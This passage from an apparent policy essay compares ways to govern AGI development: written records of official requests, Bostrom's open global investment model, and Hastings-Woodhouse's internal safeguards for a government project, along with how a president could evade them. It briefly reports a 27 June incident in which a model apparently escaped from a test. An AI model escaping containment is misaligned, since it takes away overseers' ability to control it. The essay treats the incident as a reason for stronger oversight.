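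Congress could reduce the problem without taking over any company. It could require officials to put every request to delay, change or restrict a model in writing, with reasons, and to send a copy to a committee. Companies could still comply voluntarily, but everyone involved would have a record of who asked for what. Officials might resist because informal requests are quicker to make, and officials can more easily deny having made them.

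### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom would move in the other direction, by spreading ownership widely and making nationalisation harder. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. In his version with a single American company, its features include:

- several classes of shares, with the strongest voting rights perhaps reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI;
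- a high limit on any one country's holding, for example 20%;
- a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for internal oversight;
- promises from the American government not to seize the company or impose special taxes on it, and data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

The American government could still block unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models, but it would promise to give up the power to take over the company. Sanders's tax on half of the stock would break that promise.

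The model is attractive mainly because it gives foreigners a formal role. A national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare the two models. It measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Global share ownership is also very unequal, but somewhat less so, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

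This comparison is more informative about wealth than about accountability. Shareholders have votes in proportion to their money, and most people in poor countries have no money to invest. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for these people. Small investors also have little reason to study a company's safety record. Three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

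Anthropic's stock market listing shows how wide ownership can leave control with a few founders and trustees. Bostrom's model also permits founder shares, although he would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. An investor without a meaningful vote belongs to an accountability forum only in the weak sense that she can sell her shares.

Wide ownership would also create an accountability gap. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders will resist attempts to seize the company, but they might also resist a costly safety rule because it would reduce the value of their shares. Schneier's worry about one government with a stake would then apply to politicians and investors in many countries.

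Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI advanced very quickly. In that case he would accept regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a public-private partnership. The arrangement would then come close to soft nationalisation, and outsiders would again have trouble telling who had decided what.

### Safeguards inside a single government project

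In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has already taken control of AGI development and takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals are meant to build checks into the project that would survive pressure from its leaders. One advantage of a single project is that it could set one rule for when to stop without the risk that an American rival would ignore it.

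| Feature | How it would work | What a president could do |
|---|---|---|
| Board with binding authority | Civilian experts, empowered by an act of Congress, approve large training runs and internal uses of new models | Dismiss members who vote no |
| Internal audit | A specialist team, perhaps under its own inspector general, looks for weaknesses in the safety measures | Dismiss the inspector general |
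| Dissent channel | A panel must try to resolve a technical objection, and a representative can speak for the employee so that she stays anonymous | Withdraw her security clearance, if officials learn who she is |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer pauses need approval from more senior people and finally the board | Replace the people who approve longer pauses |

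The board would vote before the main training begins, after it ends, before employees use the model, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical staff would have to argue from evidence that going ahead was safe, and the board could approve only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest model, because the safety board for nuclear weapons plants can only advise.

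Her reporting rules would require staff to report certain dangerous abilities as soon as a model showed them. On 27 June these rules would have mattered more than the right to halt a run, because OpenAI's on-call staff did not want to stop the test. If the list of reportable abilities had included escaping from a test, the report would have gone automatically to auditors who had no part in running the test. For emergencies, she suggests a channel like the one that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

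These features would partly close the private lab's gap. None would help an outsider the project had injured, so the state project's gap would remain.

They also depend heavily on the president's co-operation. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, nine months before *Slaughter*. Under that ruling, a president could probably dismiss board members who refused to approve a run. But if the law required a minimum number of votes for approval, he could not rely on dismissals alone. The law on temporary appointments generally does not let a president fill seats on independent multi-member boards with acting members, so he would need the Senate's help to replace those he dismissed.

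A president might simply order the project to start without the board's vote, perhaps claiming that his powers as commander in chief allowed it. Several bodies could then try to enforce the law, each with a serious handicap:

- A court could declare the order unlawful, but first it would need a claimant with standing. Advocacy groups and individual members of Congress usually have none.
- Congress could forbid spending on any run the board had not approved. Officials who knowingly broke that rule would commit a crime, but the prosecutors answer to the president, and he can pardon the offenders.
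- Congress could impeach the president, but removing him takes two-thirds of the Senate.
- A contractor could refuse to start the run. It might fear an investigation under the next administration, but it could also lose its contract at once.

The contractor may be the most practical of these, because it would have to act before the run began and would know that the board had not voted. Congress could strengthen the contractor's position by guaranteeing payment if it refuses an order the statute forbids.

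The others could act only if they found out. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous abilities to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the team that estimates risk. All of them work inside the project or under the president. Congress receives some inspectors' findings under existing law, but normally only twice a year. A statute could require that urgent reports of dangerous abilities go to the intelligence committees at the same time, so that a president who dismissed the board could not also keep Congress from learning why.
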